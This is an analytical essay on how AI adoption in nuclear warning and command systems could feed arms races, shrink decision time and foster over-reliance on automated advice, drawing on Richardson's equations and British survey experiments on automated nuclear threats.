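# How arms races, lost trust and automation bias could reinforce one another as AI enters nuclear systems

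## Nuclear warning, command and the idea of a feedback loop

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that a nuclear-armed state uses to watch for attack and to order or withhold the use of its nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons. As armed forces adopt artificial intelligence, analysts and officials have begun to ask what happens when it enters nuclear systems. Much of the public debate has been about a machine that launches missiles on its own. A less dramatic worry is that the use of AI in intelligence, warning or advice could reinforce itself. One state's adoption could give its rivals a reason to adopt AI too, or give its own officers a reason to rely on the software more, with each step leaving less time and less trust. Whether that happens depends on how a warning travels, how many minutes the people handling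 it have, and what AI already does in that process.

### From sensor to launch order

Public sources describe the American system in far more detail than any other. It consists of perhaps 250 ground, space and airborne systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the Pentagon is replacing many of them. Upkeep and modernisation together are projected to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

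If Russia fired land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States, they would arrive in about 30 minutes, the Congressional Research Service estimates in its paper on launch authority; missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half that time. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, reconstructs what would happen in the meantime. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, and to a command centre in the Pentagon.

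AI could help nuclear warning systems separate real signals from noise. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other proposals would use AI to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or to look for unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor.

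Crews at STRATCOM and NORAD then assess the warning. They assign it an initial level of confidence and look for confirmation from a source that works on a different physical principle, in practice ground radar. Five radar sites with a range of some 3,000 miles would detect an ICBM about ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missile started. The natural use for AI at this stage is fusion, which merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture. Satellites and radar are useful as a check on each other because they can fail independently, but software that merges their data before a person has seen either source could weaken that check.

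Duty officers then bring in increasingly senior people until, if the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call him in immediately. The head of STRATCOM would likely brief him on the strike options in the "black book", a set of plans prepared in advance. Planners can also build a new option during the crisis, but only a small one, because lawyers and staff still have to review it. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI might help by recommending options or tracking which targets earlier strikes had destroyed.

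The president alone makes the decision, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say he has less than ten minutes for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, estimates two or three minutes at best. Rough arithmetic can account for both figures. If a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive, seventeen remain after subtracting ten for radar confirmation, one to send the order and two to fire the ICBMs. Those seventeen minutes must also cover gathering the conference, the briefing and the identity checks. For a submarine-launched missile that arrives in fifteen minutes, the same subtraction leaves almost no time, although radar would probably detect a closer launch sooner.

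The launch order itself takes little time. The president proves his identity with a code card, and the Pentagon command centre turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. ICBM crews can fire two minutes after they receive it. Submarines need about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle, or 12 according to Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. Nobody can recall a missile once it has been launched. Without giving AI the power to order a launch, governments could use it at this last stage to guard the networks against intruders or to get messages through when communications are damaged.

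These deadlines bind only if the president wants to fire the ICBMs before the incoming warheads destroy them, a practice known as launch on warning. He can also wait, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines at sea would likely survive. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes, no rule obliges him to launch on a warning, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces can absorb a first attack. Critics reply that a system built for speed pushes a president to launch quickly. Both points seem right, because the pressure is real but a government could ease it by changing its policy.

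### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first or build up its forces out of fear of another state. Its first part, crisis stability, means that even in a confrontation, neither side thinks attacking now would be better than waiting. Its second part, arms-race stability, means that neither side thinks it needs more weapons or new technology to stay safe.

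Both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who called a balance stable only when neither side, by striking first, could destroy the other's ability to strike back. But a step that strengthens one kind of stability can weaken the other. A state that hides more missiles on mobile launchers makes a surprise attack on itself less tempting, which helps in a crisis, but its rival may count the launchers and order more of its own.

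AI could give leaders more or less reason to wait before launching nuclear weapons. Better warning gives them firmer grounds for waiting, but better tracking of mobile launchers and submarines weakens those grounds for the states that own them. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a state fears for its second-strike capability, the more attractive it finds risky forms of automation. Insecurity would then lead to automation, and if that automation made rivals insecure too, this would create a feedback loop.

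### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A feedback loop is a chain of causes and effects in which the last effect influences the first cause. In a reinforcing loop, this enlarges the original change, as in a bank run, where withdrawals frighten other depositors into withdrawing. In a balancing loop, it counteracts the change, as when a thermostat turns on the heating after a room cools.

How much this matters depends on the gain, here written f: the share of a change that returns after one trip round the loop. Imagine a state that buys 100 missiles. Its rival responds, and the response leads the first state to buy 50 more, then 25, then about 12, and so on. The gain is 0.5. The total is the original push multiplied by

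1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f),

which for f = 0.5 is 2, so the state ends up with 200 missiles. At a gain of 0.9 the multiplier is 10 and the state ends up with 1,000. At exactly 1 every round adds another 100 and the total never settles; above 1 each round is larger than the last. A balancing loop has a negative gain. With f = −0.5 the formula gives two thirds, and a third of the original push disappears.

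A reinforcing loop does not necessarily grow without limit. With a gain of 0.3, it amplifies the initial change only modestly, and "AI causes an arms race" would be a poor description of it. The multiplier is also much more sensitive to changes in gain when the gain is already high. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the multiplier from 5 to 10. Small errors in estimating the gain of a strong loop therefore produce large errors in the forecast.

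There is no accepted way to measure f for rivalry between nuclear states, and the formula assumes that f stays the same on every trip around the loop. In practice, f can fall as budgets run out, factories reach capacity, and officials become more careful after a bad scare. The length of a trip also matters, because governments have years to step in during a round of weapons procurement but may have only minutes during a round of alerts and counter-alerts in a crisis.

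There are balancing forces in this field too. Concern about hasty launches led Congress, in its defence act for 2019, to ask for a study of ways to give the president more time to decide on using nuclear weapons. Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out that study in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. A study doesn't give the president more time by itself, but a balancing loop would begin this way.

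### What is known about AI in nuclear systems in late 2026

For decades, nuclear operations have used rule-based programs, which follow if-then instructions written by hand. Agahi describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the output. The open question is about newer systems that learn from data.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence and planning in Iran. Their one example of progress in nuclear operations was the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

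Isabelle Williams sounds more alarmed in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026). She writes that AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, but she names no specific nuclear system, and many of her examples come from conventional wars. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but he thought its arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain".

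These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on where one draws the border of the nuclear system. A program that labels satellite images for ordinary intelligence officers is formally outside NC3, but its labels may end up in a president's briefing. Direct use of learning systems in nuclear warning or command remains unconfirmed, while indirect influence is likely but hard to document from outside.

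The clearest public plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a September 2026 call for bids from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The office asked companies for AI that merges video, satellite, radar and classified intelligence data into one picture of space and missile threats. The system must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two. Its alerts, each with a confidence score, should serve "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". "On the loop" generally means that a person supervises and can step in, without approving each action.

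The call never mentions nuclear weapons, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) treats it as a missile-defence project. Agahi infers a connection with nuclear early warning, which is reasonable because some of the radars that serve nuclear warning also serve missile defence. But the call is a request for prototypes, and nobody has shown that such a system works, let alone that the nuclear forces rely on it. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported in the summer of 2026 that Admiral Richard Correll, who heads STRATCOM, had also listed AI integration among the current modernisation efforts.

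Much less is public about Russia and China. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". *Армагедон на автопилот* ("Armageddon on autopilot"), by Schwartz and Horowitz, says that Perimeter monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator if contact with the leadership failed. Perimeter was highly automated, but it predates modern AI and left the last step to a person. American officials worry about Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, because it is unmanned, but their concern is little evidence of how its software works. China agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but how it uses AI in its warning network is not public. Vaddi calls the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret".

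Correll warned in August 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, that AI may let adversaries speed up their targeting in ways that shorten decision times and raise the risk of escalation. Planners who believe this will prepare for rival systems that secrecy keeps them from seeing. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is adding AI to its nuclear command could be destabilising. Other possibilities, such as a language model that proposes nuclear strikes to a president or a Russian launch system that runs without people, are still speculation.

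### What a human in the loop controls

A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to make or approve a given decision. The United States adopted one in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to involve a person in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons (quoted in ChinaTalk). Britain and France made similar commitments later that year. In its defence act for 2025, Congress included a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the principle that executing a launch order requires positive human action.

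Such a rule matters because it bars a machine from firing on its own authority. A person in the chain can also stop an error, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he judged a satellite warning to be false. But the rule still allows AI elsewhere in the system. Chris McGuire, who proposed language of this kind while at the White House, told ChinaTalk that reading it as "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong", and that AI has to be throughout the system, with the choice to use the weapons left to the president.

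The American wording does reach "informing" as well as executing, so it is broader than a promise about the button. But it requires a human to be present; it sets no standard for what that human gets to see. Consider an officer whose screen shows one missile track with a confidence score of 95 percent. She may approve the assessment freely and carefully, and still know nothing of the tracks that the software discarded, or of what the score would have been had one sensor been misread. With two minutes left she can hardly find out, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when they have longer. Further up, as Shanahan points out, leaders may not know that AI shaped their picture at all. The rule settles who decides. How good the decision is depends on the information, the time and the habits of trust around it, and those are what the proposed loops would change:

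- Rival programmes: one state's military AI gives another a reason to speed up its own, which then confirms the first state's fears.
- Fear of a disarming strike: AI that seems able to find hidden missiles pushes their owner toward faster launch procedures, and these alarm the other side.
- Reliance on automated advice: the more officers use a system that is usually right, the less practice they have in noticing when it is wrong.
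- Compounding false alarms: a mistaken warning prompts military moves that the other side's sensors record as preparations for attack.
- Eroding trust: secrecy about AI makes each side assume the worst, and acting on that assumption gives the other side grounds for more secrecy.

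## How rival AI programmes drive one another

A government that arms itself out of fear can easily frighten its neighbours, because they can see its weapons but can't be sure of its motives, and most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence. Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for situations in which what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe. Even if neither state is aggressive or mistaken, both can end up with more weapons and less security than they started with.

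How a government should respond to a rival's build-up depends on what the rival wants. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposite ways of misjudging this. In his spiral model, the rival is afraid, and threats meant to restrain it provoke it instead. In his deterrence model, the rival is ambitious and sees restraint meant to calm it as weakness, which encourages it to go further. In both models, war results from misperception, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, because leaders wrongly believe their policy will make the other side comply. Often firmness would work and conciliation would make matters worse, or the reverse, so a government that picks the wrong model does harm.

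Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, used "misperception" broadly to include misjudging how others will react to one's own policies. According to reading notes on adambrown.info, his standard cases are the two world wars. States exaggerated each other's hostility before the first, and the aggressors underestimated other powers' willingness to fight before the second.

Some spirals do not depend on misperception. In another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the term "spiral model" covers only conflicts that feed on misperception, while "tragic" spirals come from security competition. Better information about a rival's AI programme could end a spiral based on a mistake, but it would do little if the rival's new system really were dangerous to the other state.

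### From one programme to the next

An AI spiral would begin when one state adopted AI for intelligence analysis or missile warning. A rival that knew or suspected this would see a gap and, to close it, adopt AI faster than it had planned and spend less time on tests. The first state would see the rival rushing AI into its forces, take this as confirmation of its own fears, and speed up in turn.

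Anna Miskelley argues in American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* that when one state gains AI that others lack, its adversaries will race to catch up. Her precedent is the dreadnought, the British battleship that set off a naval race with Germany before the First World War. She offers no evidence that AI has had this effect, and the parallel is weak in one respect, because Germany could count British battleships. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms inspectors also depend on physical measurements and have nothing comparable for AI. Planners who cannot measure a rival's AI will probably assume it is near the most dangerous end of the plausible range.

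Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), describe the Pentagon's plan for a single command network across all the armed services. The network is meant to give commanders AI software that analyses battlefield data and proposes actions, and the plan lists integration with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), "where appropriate", as a main line of effort. An American officer may see that as routine, but a Russian or Chinese officer could reasonably see it as the start of AI in the nuclear system. Klare and Liang fear that one side will seek a breakout advantage, that the other will respond, and that the incentive to "automate first and assess risks later" will come to dominate American policy.

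States in such a competition are most likely to cut back on testing. Testing takes time, which a state that believes it is behind cannot spare. It is also hard for rivals to observe, so one state's care gives the others no reason to slow down. And part of the risk of skipping tests falls on other countries, since a false alarm in one country's warning system endangers the country it would retaliate against. Economists would expect too little testing under these conditions even without a race. This argument is only an inference from incentives. Klare and Liang present hasty automation as a danger for Congress to guard against, but do not document a nuclear state shortening its tests because of a rival.

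### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker better known for his work on weather forecasting, put the idea of an arms race into two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the armament levels of the two states, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly each state's own armament level slows its further buildup, because weapons cost money and taxpayers tire of paying for them. The constants g and h represent influences unrelated to the rival's arms, such as an old grievance or a territorial ambition. Goodwill would make these constants negative. For AI, x and y could represent how far each state has integrated the technology into its forces, and g and h would include the commercial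 availability of good software.

The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. Solving the two equations together gives

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

The two states settle at these levels only if drag outweighs reaction, meaning that ab is greater than kl. Equivalently, the loop gain f = kl/ab must be less than 1. If the first state adds one unit, the second eventually adds l/b units, and the first then adds k/a times that, which is f units.

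In the simplest case, a = b = 1, g = h = 1 and k = l, and both states settle at a level of 1/(1 − k). If neither reacted to the other, each would stop at 1. With k = 0.5 they stop at 2, with 0.8 at 5, and with 0.9 at 10. When k is exactly 1, both levels rise by one unit per unit of time for ever, and above 1 the rise accelerates. Gains of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 also multiply a single push by 2, 5 and 10, but k covers only half the loop, from one state to the other. The gain for the full loop is k², or 0.25, 0.64 and 0.81. The levels still reach 2, 5 and 10 because both states supply a push.

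An arms race that will level off can look for a long time like one that will keep growing. Suppose both states start from zero. After two units of time, they have each reached about 1.8 if k is 0.9 and about 2.2 if k is 1.1. The lower value of k leads to a steady level of 10 and the higher one to growth without limit, but an analyst with patchy intelligence could hardly tell the two cases apart at that stage. Military AI is young, so anyone who says today that it is or isn't a runaway race is claiming to see a difference that small.

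The misperceptions Jervis described also fit into the equations, because a state reacts to what it believes its rival has. If k and l are both 0.8 and each state sees the other accurately, the levels settle at 5. If both states overestimate each other's level by a quarter, they behave as if k and l were 1, and the levels climb without limit. Secrecy about AI could cause this on its own, even if neither government became more nervous.

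Richardson knew his equations left a lot out, and said they described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The governments in his model do not plan ahead, bargain or learn, and their coefficients never change. He also reduced each arsenal to one number. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a well-tested filter for satellite data and an untested program that drafts strike options would both simply raise x. The equations have no term for testing, so they leave out the most worrying part of the AI spiral, in which a state becomes more dangerous by checking less.

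Richardson's equations have a mixed fit with real arms races. His main example was the combined military spending of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other from 1909 to 1913. The yearly increase rose almost exactly in line with the total, as his equations imply. But that comparison has only four data points, and any exponential growth in spending would produce a similar pattern, whatever its cause. Later statistical work on American and Soviet budgets often found that each side's spending followed its own past more closely than it followed the rival's spending. Studies of India and Pakistan have found a somewhat better fit. Even when two budgets rise together, the states may be reacting to each other or to something else. For military AI, there is also no agreed measure of x. The equations help show what a claim about an arms race implies, but they are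 much less useful for forecasting.

### What the Estonia experiments measured

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on how people in Britain react to a nuclear threat that a computer would carry out. These are the closest anyone has come to running an experiment on two rival AI programmes.

In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine has formally ended and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia. Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a duty to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, he would make the final decision to launch himself. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically once Russian early-warning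 systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz then measured a threat's credibility and its effectiveness. Credibility is how likely respondents think Russia is to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the red line. Effectiveness is how much the threat makes them oppose crossing it.

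The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about 400 for each version. All of them had first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, and had answered the same questions about it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier draft of the study, reports in detail how their answers changed after they read an explicit nuclear threat. The share who thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because respondents then saw it as more threatening, were more willing to raise military spending significantly, and were less supportive of giving up Britain's nuclear weapons.

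A weakness of this part of the study is that everyone read the vague warning first and the explicit threat second. People who answer the same questions twice, with a more alarming text in between, may guess what the researchers expect. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of such guessing, and the effects are large, so the direction is probably right, though the exact size is less reliable.

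The comparison between the two explicit threats is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to read one or the other. Automating the threat raised their estimate of the probability of Russian nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also raised the share strongly opposed to crossing the line from 10.9 to 20 percent, and the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. But it did not significantly raise threat perception, support for military spending or opposition to disarmament, although Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted all three.

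They repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 members of the public, but dropped the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. In October 2024 they used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Because so few people were available, each MP read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Public, 2023 (800) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
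|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of Russian nuclear use | up 12.3 points | up | no significant change |
| Support for crossing the red line | down | no significant change | down about 9 points |
| Perceived risk of accidental launch | up more than 13 points | up | no significant change |

The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not a computer would decide, yet they were less willing to cross the line when a computer would. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate for the automated system, which cannot be reasoned with, and leaned toward avoiding the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought they could more easily explain a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. Neither explanation has been tested yet. The shift among MPs was only 0.18 on a seven-point scale, which sounds much smaller than the nine-point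 figure.

Explicit nuclear threats made the British public want more arms. This supports a reaction coefficient above zero in the spiral, at least for threats and in public opinion. It does not show that automation adds to the reaction. However, a real effect could have gone undetected, because threat perception was already high once Putin had made any explicit nuclear threat and had little room to rise. Whether politicians would react in the same way is unknown, because there was no space to ask the MPs about threat perception, spending or disarmament.

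The experiments did not test the other steps of the spiral. Support for a larger defence budget does not imply support for military AI, let alone for military AI with less testing. The Russian system in the scenario also differs greatly from what states are adopting now. It fires nuclear weapons by itself, and a president announces it during an invasion. If a state quietly bought software for sorting satellite images, the purchase might frighten a rival's planners more than its voters, or it might not frighten anyone.

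### Automating in order to be believed

The experiments reveal a different incentive that does not depend on a rival programme. Threatening a nuclear-armed state is hard because carrying out the threat would probably bring ruinous retaliation, and the target knows this. Thomas Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers are roped together, neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move toward the edge until the other gives in for fear of a slip.

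Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating launch would commit a state more firmly than delegating launch authority to officers or putting missiles on high alert, because those measures still leave a person to choose to fire. A computer would not weigh the cost of nuclear war unless it was instructed to. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the situation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve or crash. The Soviet Union's semi-automated Perimeter system used part of this logic to guarantee retaliation, whereas in the Estonian scenario it protects a conquest.

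Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think most leaders would not take such a risk. They expect the temptation to arise in states that fear losing their leadership to a first strike, that expect AI to make conventional defeat very fast, or that are already losing on the battlefield. Such a state would also have to convince others that its automated system exists, and it could hardly do so by sharing the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, every leader also has a reason to claim to have such a system without building one, which makes honest claims harder to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a reasonable chance that the system is real may be enough to make a target hesitate. Their experiments cannot settle this, because respondents were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system existed.

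In Richardson's model, this incentive is part of g, the push that does not depend on the rival's level. It could start a spiral, but it is less clear that it would sustain one. In a game of chicken, the best response to a driver who has already thrown out the steering wheel is to swerve, because throwing out one's own as well guarantees a crash. A government facing an automated threat therefore gains little in that crisis from automating its own launches. It does have a reason to automate first next time and, in the longer run, to buy more arms, so the danger is a rush to commit early more than AI programmes steadily driving one another.

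The incentive is also modest. Schwartz and Horowitz call the incentives "somewhat limited" because the MPs, who are closer to real decisions, did not find the automated threat more credible. In the first study, support for crossing the red line was still between 42 and 47 percent across the two versions, even after an explicit nuclear threat.

### Doubts about the race

The adoption of military AI may not be an arms race. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the label fits badly, because AI takes up a small part of defence budgets and is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. He still worried that competition would tempt states to skimp on safety. In 2026, he and Michael Depp said that nuclear operations were a low priority in the Pentagon's use of AI. This casts doubt on the idea of a race to bring AI into nuclear forces, since the United States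 would be one of the main competitors.

States also have domestic reasons to adopt AI. A speaker at the *PONI Live Debate*, held by the Washington think tank CSIS, called AI tools appropriate "across just about the entire NC3 system", except for automated authority to release weapons. Someone who believes that would want AI in the system whether or not Russia or China had any. Private companies, as Fujimoto and Benz note, now drive AI development and compete for their own reasons, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. If every government adopts AI because the software is cheap and capable, their programmes will grow side by side and look just like a race from outside, while k and l stay close to zero.

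Low spending is a weaker argument. A small program in a warning centre could shorten a decision by minutes, or make two governments lose confidence in each other, and barely show in a budget. Even if spending shows no arms race, rivalry could still be changing how carefully states test AI.

Horowitz (2026) makes the best case for optimism on that question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He argues that militaries want systems that work, and that systems with large safety flaws do not. They test new equipment strictly, and the fear that nobody can fully validate AI in critical systems is already a main obstacle to its adoption in the American forces. Leaders also want to control any escalation themselves and are reluctant to limit their own options. He asks why a military would fully automate its early warning, given the consequences of a mistake.

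Even a cautious military could run every test it has on a warning algorithm and still field one that fails when it is needed. Developers have no real nuclear attacks to train or test the algorithm on, as Horowitz himself says, and must rely on simulations. Armed forces already have many systems with flaws nobody wanted, such as networks with cyber vulnerabilities. Horowitz argues that a hackable network works well until someone hacks it, while a badly trained algorithm may fail without an enemy's help. Officers therefore have more reason to distrust the algorithm, but their distrust doesn't give them a way to confirm that it works.

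Horowitz also allows for periods when people think a technology is better than it is. His worst case is AI that improves at a moderate speed. If it improves quickly, it becomes reliable before it does much harm, and if it improves slowly, officers can see that it isn't ready. In between, militaries may be enthusiastic enough to deploy it while it still has serious faults. Early accidents could then create a balancing loop by giving bureaucracies a reason to oppose the technology. Militaries can also adopt technology too slowly, as when leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles after better ones had matured.

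The wish for control seems to me the more limited half of the argument.

The wish for control explains well why a president would refuse to let a computer launch missiles, but not why he would refuse software that ranks threats or drafts options, since he would still give the order. Most of the AI now nearing use in nuclear systems is advisory. In autocracies, the wish for control may even favour more automation. Horowitz points out that a ruler who distrusts his own officers could value algorithms because they leave fewer people between him and a launch.

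His largest exception, which he and his colleagues had already made in 2019, is for states that doubt their second-strike forces. He says North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting than other states do. He also concedes that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons is "a large caveat" to his claim that governments avoid systems they might not control.

Under Richardson's condition, one cautious state can keep a race with an anxious one from escalating without limit, because stability depends on the product of k and l. If a, b, g and h stay at 1, and the cautious state reacts with k = 0.2 and the anxious one with l = 2, the product is 0.4 and the levels settle at 2 for the cautious state and 5 for the anxious one. The state with less confidence in its own deterrent still ends up relying more on AI.

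## Fear of a disarming strike and the loss of decision time

A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has less reason to wait for confirmation that a warning is real. AI could create that expectation by helping a rival find hidden missiles or by helping hackers enter the networks that carry launch orders. The government might respond by planning to launch on warning, letting lower-ranking commanders fire (known as predelegation), or automating part of the process. Its rival would then have more to fear and less time to react, because these forces could fire sooner and fewer people could stop a mistake. If the rival made the same changes, the first government would face the same danger, completing the loop. This loop can move faster than the arms buildup in Richardson's model, because weapons take years to build but orders can be changed in hours.

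### Schelling's reciprocal fear

Long before military AI, Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* how a small chance of attack could grow because each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. In his example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling called this growth a "multiplier" effect and examined whether it could trap two players who reason correctly and understand their predicament.

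Better tracking of a rival's missiles could make a state more willing to strike first, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the state's loss is 100 if it is struck first, 60 if it strikes first, and zero if there is peace. The loss of 60 comes from the rival retaliating with whatever survives. If the state puts the chance of an attack at p, its expected loss is 100p if it waits and 60 if it strikes, so striking looks better once p is above 0.6. Better tracking would let the state destroy more of the rival's missiles and suffer less retaliation. If this cuts the loss from striking first to 30, the threshold falls to 0.3.

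The rival knows that the threshold has fallen, so it has reason to expect an attack. Suppose both states have the same technology, but neither knows the other's exact cost of striking first. Before tracking improves, each thinks the other's cost is between 40 and 80, with every value equally likely. Afterwards, the range is 10 to 50. Each initially puts the chance that the other will attack at 0.2.

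With the old range, a state that puts the chance of its rival attacking at 0.2 would strike only if its cost were below 20, and no cost in that range is so low. Each side can work this out, so the fear disappears. With the new range, a quarter of the possible costs are below 20, so each side should raise its estimate to 0.25. But a rival that reasons the same way would then strike at any cost below 25, which raises the chance to 0.375. The next two rounds raise it to 0.69 and then to 1, so both states attack even though both preferred peace. The tipping point, above which fear grows instead of fading, has dropped from two thirds to one sixth.

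Real leaders have other choices, such as calling each other, dispersing their forces or waiting for better information. Few would start a nuclear war over an estimated 0.3 probability of being attacked. Between large nuclear powers, striking first would probably bring a country almost as much harm as being struck, because so many of the other side's weapons would survive to retaliate. That puts the threshold for striking near 1. AI would make this trap dangerous only if it greatly reduced the retaliation an attacker expects.

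### Finding mobile missiles

A missile launcher that moves through forests or along roads is hard to hit because information about its position quickly goes out of date. Klare and Liang of the Arms Control Association think such launchers may lose their protection before submarines do. Finding the launchers reliably requires live surveillance and knowledge of their crews' routines. Swarms of reconnaissance drones could help, as could algorithms that process radar, satellite and electronic data.

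A counterforce strike, an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces, takes more than finding them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that the attacker would have to track every launcher at once across a large country, send the positions to its strike forces and get weapons to the launchers. The launchers would move in the meantime, and their crews would be trying to hide unless the attack came without a preceding crisis.

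Delay matters so much because the area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of the elapsed time. As a rough illustration, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, and about 1,260 square kilometres after half an hour. If one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, the attacker needs about five warheads per launcher after ten minutes and 45 after half an hour. Knowing the roads would lower both figures.

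Weapons that are already nearby could shorten the delay further. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the United States might now need two or three nuclear weapons to destroy a launcher in a forest if it missed or wasn't sure of a hit. A loitering conventional weapon, which circles over an area until it receives a target, might destroy the launcher faster. Vaddi thought this could eventually allow the United States to keep fewer nuclear weapons and help arms control. The launcher's owner would probably be more worried about the weapon overhead than reassured by those possible benefits.

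Even a fast attacker would have to destroy almost all of its opponent's launchers. If it has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, five survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about one in 200. At 99 percent per launcher, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 60 percent, but the chance of destroying a force of twelve is 89 percent. These figures assume that misses are independent, whereas one good type of decoy could fool the software repeatedly. AI will probably make mobile launchers more vulnerable without making an attack on a large force safe, but countries with small forces have much more reason to worry.

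### Finding submarines

Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that he was "profoundly worried" about missile submarines. AI is good at finding faint signals in noise, and he does not think the United States can count on hiding vessels hundreds of feet long over the next five to ten years, let alone the next fifty. He would still build the new Columbia-class submarines, but plan for the possibility that an enemy can find them. Vaddi doesn't think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, but he said even a 10 percent increase in risk could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

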